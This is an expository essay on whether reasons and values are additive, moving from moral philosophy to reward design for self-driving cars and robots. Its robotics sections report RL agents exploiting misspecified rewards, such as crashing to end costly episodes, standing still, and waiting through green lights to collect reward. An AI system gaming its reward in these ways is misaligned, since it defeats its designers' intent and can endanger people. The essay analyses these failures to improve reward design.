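Keeling considers a movable threshold, which would treat ties as "do not act" when both reasons are needed and as "act" when one suffices. Something has to determine which treatment applies. The fact that both reasons are needed cannot do this, because it is a fact about what one should do, which the model is meant to explain. A ranking of the factors cannot do it either, because the same two factors can occur in both kinds of case. For example, a witness who is asked whether she saw both defendants enter the bank should say yes only if she saw both, but if she is asked whether she saw either, she should say yes even if she saw only one. Keeling also considers leaving ties to personal judgement. If the judgement follows a principle, the theory should include that principle, and if it follows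 none, the answer is arbitrary.

Another change is to add a fixed amount, or *bias*, to every total. A bias of −1 turns the totals in the table into 1, −1, −1 and −3, which fits cases where both reasons are needed. A bias of +1 gives 3, 1, 1 and −1, which fits cases where one suffices. Keeling objects that no single bias fits both kinds of case, so we again have to explain what selects it. He also objects that the bias adds a reason that matches nothing people consider when they deliberate.

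Keeling is clearly right that making the weights imprecise does not help. Suppose each weight can be anything from 0.5 to 1. When only one factor is present, the total can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of an exact tie, so a rule is still needed to settle whether to act. The answer is "no" if every choice of weights must favour acting, and "yes" if only one must.

The last change gives absent factors a value of 0 instead of −1. Suppose you promised your grandmother to give money to homeless people when you could afford to, and you meet someone in need. The promise and kindness each have a weight of 10, so either is enough to take the total above zero. But when both reasons are needed, neither weight can be above zero, because that reason would then be enough on its own. Two such weights cannot add up to a positive total.

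This last change works much better once the model includes ordinary reasons against acting. In another of Keeling's examples, you should buy a plant only if it needs little watering and flowers in summer. Each feature could count 10 in favor of buying, and the price 15 against. In the shop example, the beans and the scarf could each count 10 in favor of going in, and the trouble of going in 5 against.

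| Factors present | Buy the plant | Go into the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 − 15 = 5 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| One | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Neither | −15 | −5 |

The same model, with a threshold of zero, gives the right answer in all these situations. Keeling accepts that a bias makes the version with zeros work, and he limits his proof to cases in which any background reasons balance out. He sees no obvious reason to doubt that they do in his examples. But plants cost money, and in the pub example, the rarity of secret agents counts against believing that the woman is one. His objections to a bias have little force against reasons like these. Buyers do think about the price, and they know it before they decide, so there is no circularity.

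The courtroom cases are harder for the additive side. Keeling describes a witness who should testify against a defendant only if the testimony is both honest and just. He then describes someone who learns that an exam office has swapped her grade with a friend's, and says that honesty and justice are each enough reason to tell the friend. If so, both reasons are needed in the first case, but either is enough in the second. However, the absence of honesty means different things in the two cases. Dishonest testimony is a lie, which is a serious reason against giving it. If telling the friend were also a lie, justice alone would hardly be enough to require it. In the exam case, the absence of honesty must mean something milder, such as that the friend has no special claim to candour. An additive model can give a lie a large negative value and the lack of a duty to be candid a value of zero.

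### Describing the reasons differently

No bias or threshold helps with Keeling's bomb example, in which people should panic if exactly one of the two villains succeeds. Keeling takes another example of this type from John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together may be a weaker reason because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Horty's example leaves open when one should run, so suppose that heat alone counts 10 against running, rain alone 10, and both together 6, while the pleasure of running counts 8 in favour. Then one should run when it is neither hot nor raining, or when it is both, but not when it is only one of the two. No weighted sum of heat and rain gives that pattern.

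Keeling does not think these examples refute the additive view, because its defenders can say that they name the wrong reasons. The reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and the villains' movements matter only because they affect whether it does. Philosophers call a reason *derivative* if a more basic reason explains it and *ultimate* if none does. Keeling reports Roger Crisp's view that moral theory should look for the properties to which the Additive Assumption does apply. Tucker answers the running example in the same way, by saying that the basic reason is how miserable the run would be and that hot rain is less miserable than either heat or rain alone. This is a convincing account of running, but the general strategy is hard to test because, without an agreed list of ultimate reasons, a defender can dismiss any counterexample by calling its reasons derivative.

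Tucker adds that a sum must count each basic reason only once. If an act would cause severe pain, the fact that it would cause pain and the fact that the pain would be severe are both reasons against it, but the pain should not count twice. Similarly, a phone's weight already includes the weight of its processor, so the processor should not be added again.

These corrections do not cover every case. Suppose that helping Bert alone has a weight of 10, as does helping Ernie alone, but helping both has a weight of only 18. The two benefits do not overlap, and both may be basic. Tucker answers that context fixes the weights before anyone adds them. Each reason has a *default weight* apart from any context and an *embedded weight* in a particular situation. When both men can benefit, each benefit reduces the embedded weight of the other to 9, and 9 + 9 = 18.

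Dalia Drai objects that with enough freedom to adjust weights, a defender of the additive view could explain away any counterexample. Tucker replies that the adjustments have to follow general patterns, so a relationship that strengthens a reason in one case should do so in many others. This requirement limits the freedom but does not remove it, since weights of 10 and 8 would also give 18. The approach also moves the difficulty into the rule that sets the weights. If the delivery robot's speed had an embedded weight of 10 beside a person and 0 on an empty pavement, the penalties would add up correctly, but the rule that sets the weight would contain the whole safety rule.

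Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, openly accepts this kind of freedom. He treats additivity as a rule for describing what matters, not as a discovery about value. He likes cycling and music, but dislikes having both at once because he cannot focus on either. He takes this to show that the description left out something that matters to him, being able to focus. On his view, a person whose values do not seem to add up should look for what is missing and, if all else fails, can treat the complete situation as the one thing that has value.

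Schwarz says that the real requirement is *separability*, which amounts to mutual preferential independence, and that deriving a sum from it takes further technical assumptions. Robbie, a commenter on his essay, questions one of these, which is roughly that changing a single component can produce any value between two values it already produces. If what matters is whether people get the happiness they deserve, and the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values might fall into two groups with a gap between them. Schwarz agrees that the assumption could fail but doubts that the problem is serious.

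### What follows if value is additive

G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that value adds up, because he believed in *organic unities*, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* (2020) that additivity, properly defined, places almost no limits on how good or bad complete situations can be. One of his examples is the Kant-inspired view that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Adding one value for virtue and another for happiness cannot express this view, because happiness would have to contribute the same amount in both cases.

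Brown replies that this sum double-counts. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both rule out the possibility that she is vicious and unhappy, so adding their values counts that shared part twice. The mistake is clearest when someone adds a statement to itself. "She is happy and she is happy" means the same as "she is happy", so if the values simply added up, the value of her happiness would equal twice itself and would have to be zero, as would the value of everything else.

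To avoid double counting, Brown divides a complete description into parts that do not overlap. "Virtuous and happy" rules out three other combinations, and each of these exclusions can have a value of its own. The following numbers fit the Kantian view:

| Combination | Value of the situation | Value of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −5 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 0 | 1 |
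| Vicious and happy | −3 | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 0 | 1 |

Being virtuous and happy rules out the last three combinations, so its value is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Being vicious and happy rules out every combination except itself, so its value is −5 + 1 + 1 = −3. The method works for any four values. The value of ruling out a combination is the sum of all four combinations' values divided by three, minus that combination's own value. On this definition, value can be additive even though happiness helps in one case and harms in another. Contrast arguments mistakenly rely on the version that double counts, an error Brown suggests calling the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

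However, the values in the last column have little practical use. Nobody can be merely "not vicious and happy" without also being in one of the other three situations, so no choice depends on the value of that part alone. Brown calls such parts incomplete. A bicycle pedal, by contrast, can exist without a bicycle and has a value of its own. If value is additive, the bicycle's value must equal the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. Brown concludes that additivity matters only where at least some of the parts can exist independently.

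## Recorded failures of weighted sums in driving and robotics

Many of the documented driving failures of weighted sums have little to do with interactions between conditions. Often a weight was too small or a term was missing, and increasing the weight or adding the term would have fixed the problem. A designer whose collision penalty is too low can raise it without complicating the score with interaction terms, multiplied penalties or priority orders.

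### Crashing instead of parking

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. It develops eight checks for faults in a reward. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault, and failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

| Possible fault | Result |
|---|---|
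| The reward pays for behaviour instead of outcomes | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| A trip that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| The reward demands no safer driving than a drunk teenager's | 9 of 9 |
| The agent exploits a loophole | no catastrophic case, one milder one |
| The reward omits something that matters | no count |
| The reward counts the same thing twice | no count |
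| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| The publication omits part of the task description | 9 of 10 |

The totals differ because some checks need details that not every publication or its authors supplied.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. A reward function that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019 can score the crash higher. Every tenth of a second, it adds 5 for a car driving straight at 5 m/s and subtracts 0.1 for the time taken. It subtracts 10 for a collision. A car that drives for 25 seconds and then crashes scores 250 × 4.9 − 10 = 1,215, while a car that stays parked for the full 50-second episode scores −50.

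This is a fault in the weights. With a collision penalty above 1,275, the same sum would put the crash below staying parked.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

The third check is to find how often a car can crash before staying parked becomes the better policy. The example from Muslimani and colleagues had the same trade-off, and driving was still worthwhile with one crash in ten trips. Knox and colleagues express the limit as distance driven per crash.

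They compared the results with crash rates for American drivers, including a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would score higher by driving than by parking. Only one of the nine was written for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply.

A reward can penalize crashing more than staying parked and still favor very risky driving. A 2018 reward for crossing intersections by Isele and colleagues gives +1 for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision, and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. A car that never moves scores −1 over a 20-second episode. A car that crashes once in every six attempts and crosses successfully in the other five scores better, averaging about (5 − 10)/6 = −0.83 per attempt before the small time penalty.

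Designers have reason to keep collision penalties low, because the agent drives badly early in training. With a realistic penalty, it may learn not to drive at all and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent gets better, which still allows the final reward to be a sum.

The weights are hard to set because the terms have different units, such as metres, seconds and collisions. All eight groups of designers who described their process started with a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove acceptably. The result may suit only the algorithm and the roads used for tuning. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money instead, and note that the US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Using money would establish how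 much each hazard counts relative to the others, but separate prices for speed and for nearby people would still be added together, just as separate penalties are.

### Later practice

Sums remained common after these early publications. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues cite 13 papers that add the terms without weights, nine that use hand-tuned weights, and only one that puts its goals in strict order of priority. Lane-centre terms, which measure a driving habit rather than a result, were still common in the 2025 review by Delavari and colleagues.

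The weighted sum that Rowe and colleagues used in 2026 is another example. Each simulated driver gets new weights at the start of every episode but keeps them until the episode ends.

That reward does better on the parking test. Counting only the terms listed in the first section, a careful driver loses just over 3 for a crash at very low speed, while a parked car loses nothing. But reaching the destination earns 1, so a car that arrives four times for every such crash still scores better than one that stays parked. The reward therefore does not require anything close to human safety. The trained cars may still crash far less often than once every four arrivals, since a policy can be much safer than its reward requires.

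### Agents that hardly move

If a reward function penalizes collisions but doesn't reward driving, the highest possible return is 0, and an agent can get it by standing still.

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 earlier reward designs in CARLA, using the same network architecture and training settings. Two agents that received only a collision penalty averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h and never reached the destination. Another design, LORD, penalises undesirable situations without encouraging good ones, and its agent averaged 0.17 km/h. LORD-Speed, a variant that takes speed into account, averaged 18.9 km/h and completed 67% of its trips without a collision.

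The missing term explains this failure, and a sum can easily include it, but adding terms is not enough by itself. Wasif and colleagues trained four agents with summed rewards, and the share of trips each agent completed without a collision ranged from 0% to 73%. One agent, which they describe as driving aggressively, averaged only 1.25 km/h.

### Ending an episode early

When the total reward at each step is negative, an agent can benefit from ending the episode, even by crashing. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the car receives a penalty for every moment it waits, the penalties for a long wait can add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

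A penalty for waiting can make a collision score higher than staying stopped, depending on the size of the penalties and the length of the episode. The reward of Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka subtracts 1 per second while the car is stationary and 10 for a collision. If the road stays blocked for the rest of the episode, hitting the obstacle scores higher than waiting when more than ten seconds remain. The reward of Isele and colleagues subtracts only 0.05 per second of waiting, so a car would have to wait 200 seconds to lose as much as in a collision. Their episodes last at most 60 seconds, so the problem does not arise.

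Legged robots can have the same problem. Suppose a robot learning to walk gains 0.5 points per step for moving forward and loses 0.7 per step for motor effort and jolts. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, it loses 200 points. If a fall carries a penalty of 50 and ends the episode, the robot scores higher by falling at the start. It might eventually learn to walk smoothly enough to get a positive total, but it gets little practice if it keeps falling early.

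A common remedy is a small bonus for every step that the robot stays upright. With a bonus of 0.3, the clumsy robot gains 0.1 per step, or 100 per episode, so it earns more reward by staying upright. Because this remedy only adds another term to the sum, the failure does not involve an interaction. But if the bonus is too large, the robot may stand still.

### Waiting at a green light

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) report a case in which a steady reward caused trouble. They retrained Roach, a well-known driving agent for CARLA, with its original reward, which adds up terms for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and direction. Hand-written rules calculate these desired values. At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car receives the full reward for speed.

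Some of the retrained cars learned to stay stopped when the light turned green. Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that kept waiting could soon collect rewards at another red light. In many of the training runs, the cars eventually stopped doing this, but after training they still slowed down as they approached green lights. Jaeger and colleagues presume that they were trying to arrive during the next red light.

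It might seem that the reward ignored the interaction between the colour of the light and the car's speed. In fact, the speed term already contains that interaction:

| Light | Car | Reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Red | stopped | high |
| Red | moving | low |
| Green | stopped | low |
| Green | moving | high |

The car loses reward for standing at a green light, but adding rewards over time can still favor waiting. Suppose the light is red for 40 seconds and green for 5, and the car earns 1 per second when its speed suits the light. A car that never moves collects 40 of a possible 45. Driving well would earn all 45, but a beginner that drives badly will earn less than 40, and a crash would end the episode and all further rewards. The car therefore learns to wait easily and is slow to unlearn it. Jaeger and colleagues instead designed a reward for progress along the route, which the car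 can collect only once.

A related experiment varied the number of recorded steps that the training algorithm uses for each update. With 256 steps, the Roach reward produced an average driving score of 34, on a scale where 100 means completing every route without an infraction. With 1,024 steps, the score fell to 2. On many routes the cars did not drive at all. A stationary car in the right lane still receives the rewards for position and direction, and loses only some of the reward for speed.

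The failure came from training, because the same reward gave much better results with the smaller setting. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger updates make an algorithm more likely to settle on a mediocre solution. An interaction could still make the task easier to learn. For example, if position and direction earned rewards only while the car was moving, standing still would earn much less.

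### Rewarding habits instead of results

Many designers use *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. This gives the agent feedback long before it reaches the destination. Knox and colleagues found designs that rewarded overtaking or steering straight ahead, and designs that penalised changing lanes or leaving the lane centre. In the racing game, Jaritz and colleagues rewarded their car for staying near the middle of the track and acknowledged that this kept it from taking the best line.

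Changing lanes achieves little on an empty road, but it may prevent a crash when the driver alongside is swerving. A fixed penalty for changing lanes lowers the score by the same amount in both cases. To value a lane change correctly, the score would have to depend on the other driver's behaviour.

The interaction may disappear if the designer scores results instead. Suppose a reward counts only collisions, lateness and fuel. A lane change then has no value of its own, and moving away from the swerving driver raises the expected reward because it makes a collision less likely. This resembles Crisp's suggestion that moral theorists should look for the properties that do add up. In practice, though, results often arrive late. On an hour-long drive, an agent may have to make thousands of decisions before it learns whether they led to the destination.

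A reward for results can also fail because it rises linearly with progress. Knox and colleagues consider one taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway, and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. If the reward is the share of the route completed, both services average one half, yet most passengers would prefer a cancelled trip to being left halfway. The designer can fix this without an interaction term by using a nonlinear reward, such as 0.1 for half the route and 1 for all of it.

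Arrival and collision interact when success means reaching the destination without a collision. Knox and colleagues mention this as a case where a linear sum may be wrong. If success is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0, arriving adds 1 after a trip without a collision and nothing after a trip with one. An additive score can't represent this because it must give arrival the same value in both cases.

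In training, however, the problem often does not arise. Delavari and colleagues list collisions as the most common reason for ending an episode. If every collision ends the episode, no car arrives after one, so a score of 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else is correct. That score would be wrong for a car that can continue after scraping a bollard, because the car would still get 1 for arriving with a damaged door.

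### Ignoring the context

Abouelazm and colleagues criticise driving rewards for ignoring the car's situation. Many of the rewards they reviewed encourage a fixed target speed, usually the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather. They also argue that the best weights may differ between manoeuvres, so one set may not suit the whole trip.

The review describes five papers that switch between rewards depending on the state of the environment, so its claim that none of the reviewed papers adapted the reward to the context is too strong. Its objection to these five is more convincing: the designer has to write the switching conditions by hand, and their number grows quickly on realistic roads.

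The missing context is often an interaction between conditions. For example, driving at 80 km/h may be right on a dry road but dangerous on ice. The designer could still use a weighted sum by scoring the difference between the car's speed and a safe speed for the conditions.

Exceptions cause a similar problem. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no reward that relaxes one traffic rule when it conflicts with another. Suppose a car may cross a solid line only to get around a broken-down van. With a fixed penalty for crossing and a reward for saving time, the car will pass the van if the time saved is worth more than the penalty. But it will also overtake a slow tractor if that saves as much time. They recommend rulebooks, which rank rules by priority, as a better way to handle conflicts.

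### Compromises that no weights select

A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise, whatever weights the designer chooses. Suppose a delivery robot must pass between two people on opposite sides of a pavement. It can keep close to either person or go down the middle. The table gives the hazard to each person on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Route | Hazard to the person on the left | Hazard to the person on the right |
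|---|---|---|
| Along the right side | 0 | 10 |
| Down the middle | 6 | 6 |
| Along the left side | 10 | 0 |

Let a and b be positive weights for the two hazards. The three routes have penalties of 10b, 6a + 6b and 10a. The two side routes have an average penalty of 5a + 5b, which is always less than the penalty for the middle route. At least one side route therefore has a lower penalty than the middle, so the robot never takes the middle route. With equal weights, the two side routes have the same penalty, and a slight change in the weights sends the robot right up against one person or the other.

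Equal weights would select the middle route if its hazards were 4 and 4, but would no longer prefer it at 5 and 5, the midpoint between the other two routes. A designer who tries many weights and never sees the robot take the middle route might wrongly conclude that it does not exist.

*Weighted maximisation* avoids this. The robot multiplies each hazard by its weight, as before, but uses only the larger of the two results as the penalty. With equal weights, the side routes score 10 and the middle scores 6, so the robot goes down the middle. It keeps doing so as long as neither weight is more than about 1.67 times the other. With more unequal weights, it takes a side route, protecting one person at the other's expense. Each of the three routes is therefore optimal for some choice of weights.

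A weakness of penalizing only the largest hazard is that hazards of 10 and 0 get the same penalty as hazards of 10 and 9. A designer can break such ties by adding a small fraction of the ordinary sum of the hazards.

Under weighted maximisation the hazards interact, because whether reducing one helps depends on the size of the other. But the robot can choose the middle without an interaction. Squaring each hazard before adding gives penalties of 100, 72 and 100, so the middle has the lowest penalty. The squared score is still additive, because each person's contribution is independent of the other's. The original sum failed because it treated a hazard of 10 as only ten times as bad as a hazard of 1.

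Whether the middle is the better choice depends on what the hazard numbers mean. If they are probabilities of injury in some unit, a robot that chooses a side by coin toss exposes each person to an average of 5, which is less than 6. A designer who cares only about the total number of injuries should then accept the result of the plain sum, but one who wants to keep the danger to any person low on every trip has a reason to prefer the middle.

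### The failures by cause

| Failure | Cause | Is an interaction involved? |
|---|---|---|
| A crash scores higher than parking, or the reward accepts frequent crashes | The collision penalty is too small compared with the other terms | No |
| The agent hardly moves | The reward has penalties but nothing for driving | No |
| The agent crashes or falls to end the episode | Continuing costs more than ending | No |
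| The car waits through green lights | Rewards for standing at red lights add up over time | Yes, but the speed term already represents it |
| The car stays put when training uses larger updates | Training settles on easy rewards for position and direction | No, though paying them only while the car moves could help |
| A lane-change penalty discourages a manoeuvre that would prevent a crash | The reward scores a habit instead of a result | Yes, between the manoeuvre and the traffic |
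| Stopping halfway scores as well as completing half the trips | Every part of the route earns the same amount | No, a curve is enough |
| A car gets full marks for arriving after a collision | Success requires two conditions together | Yes, unless every collision ends the trip |
| The target speed is the same in all weather | The reward leaves out the context | Yes, between speed and road conditions |
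| The robot never takes the middle route | Penalties grow in proportion to each hazard | No, squaring the hazards is enough |

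## Adding terms for combinations of conditions

The most direct way to supply a missing interaction is to add a term for it. For the delivery robot, the designer multiplies condition A (faster than 1 m/s) by condition B (a person within 2 m) and sets the penalty to

S = 10·A·B

The product A·B is 1 when both conditions are true and 0 otherwise, so the penalty is correct in all four situations, and the robot slows down only beside people. The product also works in the two cases where separate penalties failed. A heavily loaded robot can pass people slowly without a penalty, and a robot on a narrow pavement slows down.

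### One term for every combination

With two conditions, four weights are enough to reproduce any set of penalties:

S = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B + w₁₂AB

Here w₀ is the penalty when neither condition holds, w₁ is what A adds when it holds alone, and w₂ is what B adds when it holds alone. The last weight, w₁₂, makes up the difference in the fourth situation, and it equals the interaction contrast. For a penalty of 10 per violation, the three two-condition rules from the first section become:

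| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Not A and B together | 10AB |
| Not A, unless B | 10A − 10AB |
| Trouble if exactly one holds | 10A + 10B − 20AB |

The method extends to any number of conditions, with one term for each combination. The designer sets the weights for single conditions first, then for progressively larger combinations. Each combination's weight is the penalty that applies when exactly those conditions hold, minus w₀ and the weights of all the smaller combinations it contains. This determines every weight uniquely, so any function of n yes-or-no conditions can be written as such a sum.

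The kitchen circuit can carry any two of four appliances at once, so each of the four possible trios gets a weight of 10. When all four appliances are on, the trios add up to 40, so the combination of all four needs a weight of −30 to bring the total back to 10.

The drawback is the number of terms. Ten conditions have this many combinations:

| Conditions in the combination | Number of terms |
|---|---|
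| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 210 |
| 5 | 252 |
| 6 to 10 | 386 |
| Total | 1,023 |

Including the fixed amount w₀, that makes 1,024 weights, as many as a table with one entry per situation. Writing the penalties as a sum saves work only if most of the weights are zero. They often are, because most pairs of conditions don't interact.

Some designers might use terms only for single conditions and pairs, which gives 55 terms for ten conditions. But a rule with three conditions, such as "do not reverse fast while a person is behind the robot", also needs a term for all three together. Terms for single conditions and pairs cannot reproduce that rule, for the same reason that terms for single conditions cannot reproduce a rule about a pair.

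Bacchus and Grove show that if some version of a score leaves out one combination of conditions, and another version leaves out a second combination, then a third version leaves out both. There is therefore never a case where a designer needs one of two interaction terms but could use either, so the designer can consider each combination separately.

### Negative terms and double counting

Negative weights are often necessary when one event triggers two penalties. Rowe and colleagues penalize hitting another vehicle by at least 3.0 and leaving the drivable area by 3.0, so a car that slides off the road into a parked van loses at least 6.0. The designer may want that, but a designer who sees this as a single accident worth 3.0 has to add back 3.0 whenever both conditions hold. Counting people who speak French or German requires the same correction, since adding the speakers of each language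 double-counts those who speak both, and one has to subtract the overlap once.

A more common mistake is to penalise two conditions separately and then add the full penalty for their combination. Suppose the robot's designer wants a penalty of 3 for moving fast (A), 3 for being near a person (B), and 10 for both at once. The score 3A + 3B + 10AB gives 16 for both instead of the intended 10. The weight of an interaction term should be the intended total minus what the lower-order terms already contribute, which here is 10 − 3 − 3 = 4.

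Old weights can also stop a correct new term from working as intended. Suppose the designer first tried to protect people by setting the speed penalty to 5, and later added 10AB without removing that penalty. Speeding on an empty pavement then scores 4 − 5 = −1, so the robot still never moves fast. The safest check is to calculate the total for every situation instead of looking at the weights one by one. For ten conditions that means 1,024 totals, which a computer can list immediately.

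### Sums over groups of conditions

In decision analysis, Peter Fishburn worked out exactly when a score can be a sum over groups of conditions instead of single ones. Two gambles must be equally good whenever they give the same probabilities to the combined settings within each group. The groups may overlap. Fishburn called this requirement *interdependent value additivity*, but most AI researchers now use Bacchus and Grove's name, *generalised additive independence*, according to Braziunas and Boutilier's *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012).

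Imagine two coin tosses that set the robot's speed and whether a person is near it. The first gives either "fast, person near" or "slow, no one near", and the second gives either "fast, no one near" or "slow, person near". An ordinary additive score must rate the tosses equally, because each makes the robot fast half the time and puts a person near it half the time. If speed and closeness are grouped into one term, the score can rate the tosses differently, because only the first can produce "fast, person near".

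The score still ignores whether violations in different groups happen together. If the rule against being on a crossing (C) at a red light (D) is added back, the penalty becomes 10AB + 10CD. Suppose a coin toss determines which rules the agent breaks. In one case, it breaks both rules on heads and neither on tails. In another, it breaks only the speed rule on heads and only the crossing rule on tails. The expected penalty is 10 in both cases. If the designer thinks that breaking both rules at once is worse than two separate violations, all four conditions have to go into one group.

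Small groups of conditions need far fewer numbers than one table covering every combination. Ten conditions in five separate pairs need five tables of four entries, or 20 numbers instead of 1,024. Bacchus and Grove point out that expected values also become easier to calculate. To find the expected value of 10AB + 10CD, a planner needs only the probabilities of the two violations, AB and CD, rather than those of all sixteen combinations of the four conditions.

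Overlapping groups bring back the problem of double counting. Suppose moving fast costs the robot 1 on an empty, dry pavement because of wear on the motor. It costs 10 beside a person on dry ground, and 6 on wet ground with nobody near. Moving slowly costs nothing. If speed interacts with people and with wet ground, but those two do not otherwise interact, then moving fast beside a person on wet ground should cost

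10 + 6 − 1 = 15

The 10 and the 6 both include the 1 for wear, so we subtract 1 from their sum. Fishburn's general formula makes this correction for any number of groups. With three groups, it adds their values, subtracts the value of each overlap between two, and adds back the value of the overlap common to all three.

The separate tables are harder to interpret than the totals. Here are two versions of the same score, showing only the fast robot:

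| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and people: nobody near | 1 | −5 |
| Speed and people: person near | 10 | 4 |
| Speed and ground: dry | 0 | 6 |
| Speed and ground: wet | 5 | 11 |

Every total is the same in both versions. For example, the penalty for moving fast beside a person on wet ground is 10 + 5 in the first and 4 + 11 in the second. But anyone who read only the first two rows of Version 2 would think the robot gets a bonus for speeding on an empty pavement. Braziunas and Boutilier explain that a designer can shift value between two groups through any condition they share, so the entries in one table mean nothing on their own.

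Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by choosing a normal setting for each condition, such as "dry ground" and "nobody near". They then ask people about one group at a time while holding the conditions that interact with that group at their normal settings. Most questions therefore involve only a few conditions, although people must still compare some complete situations to put the groups on the same scale. They tried the approach on a product configuration problem with 26 variables and found it fast enough for interactive use.

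*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that generalised additive models range from plain sums to scores with no internal structure. Describing a score as "generalised additive" is therefore not very informative unless the description also specifies which conditions share a group.

### Conditional preferences without numbers

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, records how one preference depends on other conditions without using any weights. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and prefers white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup. For each choice, the person lists the other choices that affect it, then ranks the options under each combination of those other choices, everything else being equal.

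A CP-net can state the robot's speed rule in two lines. With nobody near, fast is better than slow, and with a person near, slow is better than fast. CP-nets can also express rules that no weighted sum can express, even with a threshold. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone dressing for the evening prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white shirt if they are different. The preferred shirt therefore depends on whether exactly one of the other two garments is black.

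Preferences without numbers are a problem when the robot cannot satisfy all of them. Suppose it prefers to arrive on time and to avoid noise, but must choose between arriving late quietly and arriving on time noisily. The two separate preferences do not settle which is better. Boutilier and colleagues also leave out risk, so their method does not directly cover choices between actions with uncertain results.

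Comparing two outcomes can also be slow. If no preferences depend on each other in a circle, a computer can find the best overall outcome in time proportional to the size of the network. Even then, checking whether the network ranks one given outcome above another is *NP-hard*, according to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009). This means no known method is fast in every large case. A planner choosing among fifteen candidate trajectories may need such comparisons, because the best overall outcome may not be among them.

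### Measured speeds and distances

The term 10AB gives the same penalty for moving at 1.1 m/s when 1.9 m from a person as for moving at 5 m/s when 0.2 m away. A designer may want the penalty to grow with the size of the violation. Let the *excess* be how far the speed is above 1 m/s, and the *shortfall* how far the distance is below 2 m. Each is 0 when the robot is within that limit.

The penalty can be 10 points times the product of the excess speed in m/s and the shortfall in metres. Alternatively, it can be 10 points times the smaller of the two numbers.

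| Speed | Distance | Excess | Shortfall | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 m | 10 | 10 |
| 3 m/s | 1 m | 2 m/s | 1 m | 20 | 10 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 m/s | 1.9 m | 2 m/s | 0.1 m | 2 | 1 |
| 3 m/s | 2.5 m | 2 m/s | 0 m | 0 | 0 |

Both penalties are zero unless the robot breaks both limits, so both match the rule. But with the minimum, a robot moving at 2 m/s when it is 1 m from a person can go faster without increasing its penalty. With the product, the penalty doubles when the speed rises to 3 m/s, which suits a hazard that gets worse with speed.

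For small violations, the product gives a smaller penalty than the minimum. At 1.5 m/s and 1.5 m, the product penalty is 2.5, so a robot that gets a reward of 4 for moving fast will still do so. The minimum penalty is 5, which is enough to slow the robot down. Both penalties approach zero near the limits, so a designer who wants a penalty above 4 for every violation can keep the fixed 10AB and add one of these penalties to it.

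The minimum also depends on the units the designer chooses for speed and distance. Suppose one violation has a speed excess of 0.5 m/s and a distance shortfall of 0.1 m, and another has 0.2 m/s and 0.2 m. The minimum is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the second counts as worse. If the designer measures distance in centimetres, the shortfalls become 10 and 20, the minimums become 0.5 and 0.2, and the first counts as worse. With the product, the same change multiplies every penalty by 100 and leaves their order unchanged.

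For yes-or-no conditions, a combined term can use either the product or the minimum of the two values, because the two are equal when each value is 0 or 1. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick, 2008) describes two general ways to extend a score from yes-or-no conditions to the values in between. The *multilinear model* uses products, and the *Choquet integral* uses minimums.

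### The Choquet integral

A Choquet integral extends the weighted average by giving a weight to every set of criteria, not just to each criterion. The empty set has a weight of 0, the full set has a weight of 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers the set's weight. If two criteria together have more weight than the sum of their separate weights, they are *complementary*, meaning that a good result needs good scores on both. If they have less, they are *substitutes*, and one good score can largely make up for a bad one.

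*Comonotonicity and Choquet integrals of Hermitian operators and their applications* (2016) gives an example in which a professor compares four PhD applicants by their marks in three modules. Modules 1 and 2 each have a weight of 0.3, and module 3 has a weight of 0.2. Modules 1 and 2 together have a weight of 1, while module 3 paired with either of them has a weight of 0.4. The professor evidently cares most about applicants who are good at both modules 1 and 2.

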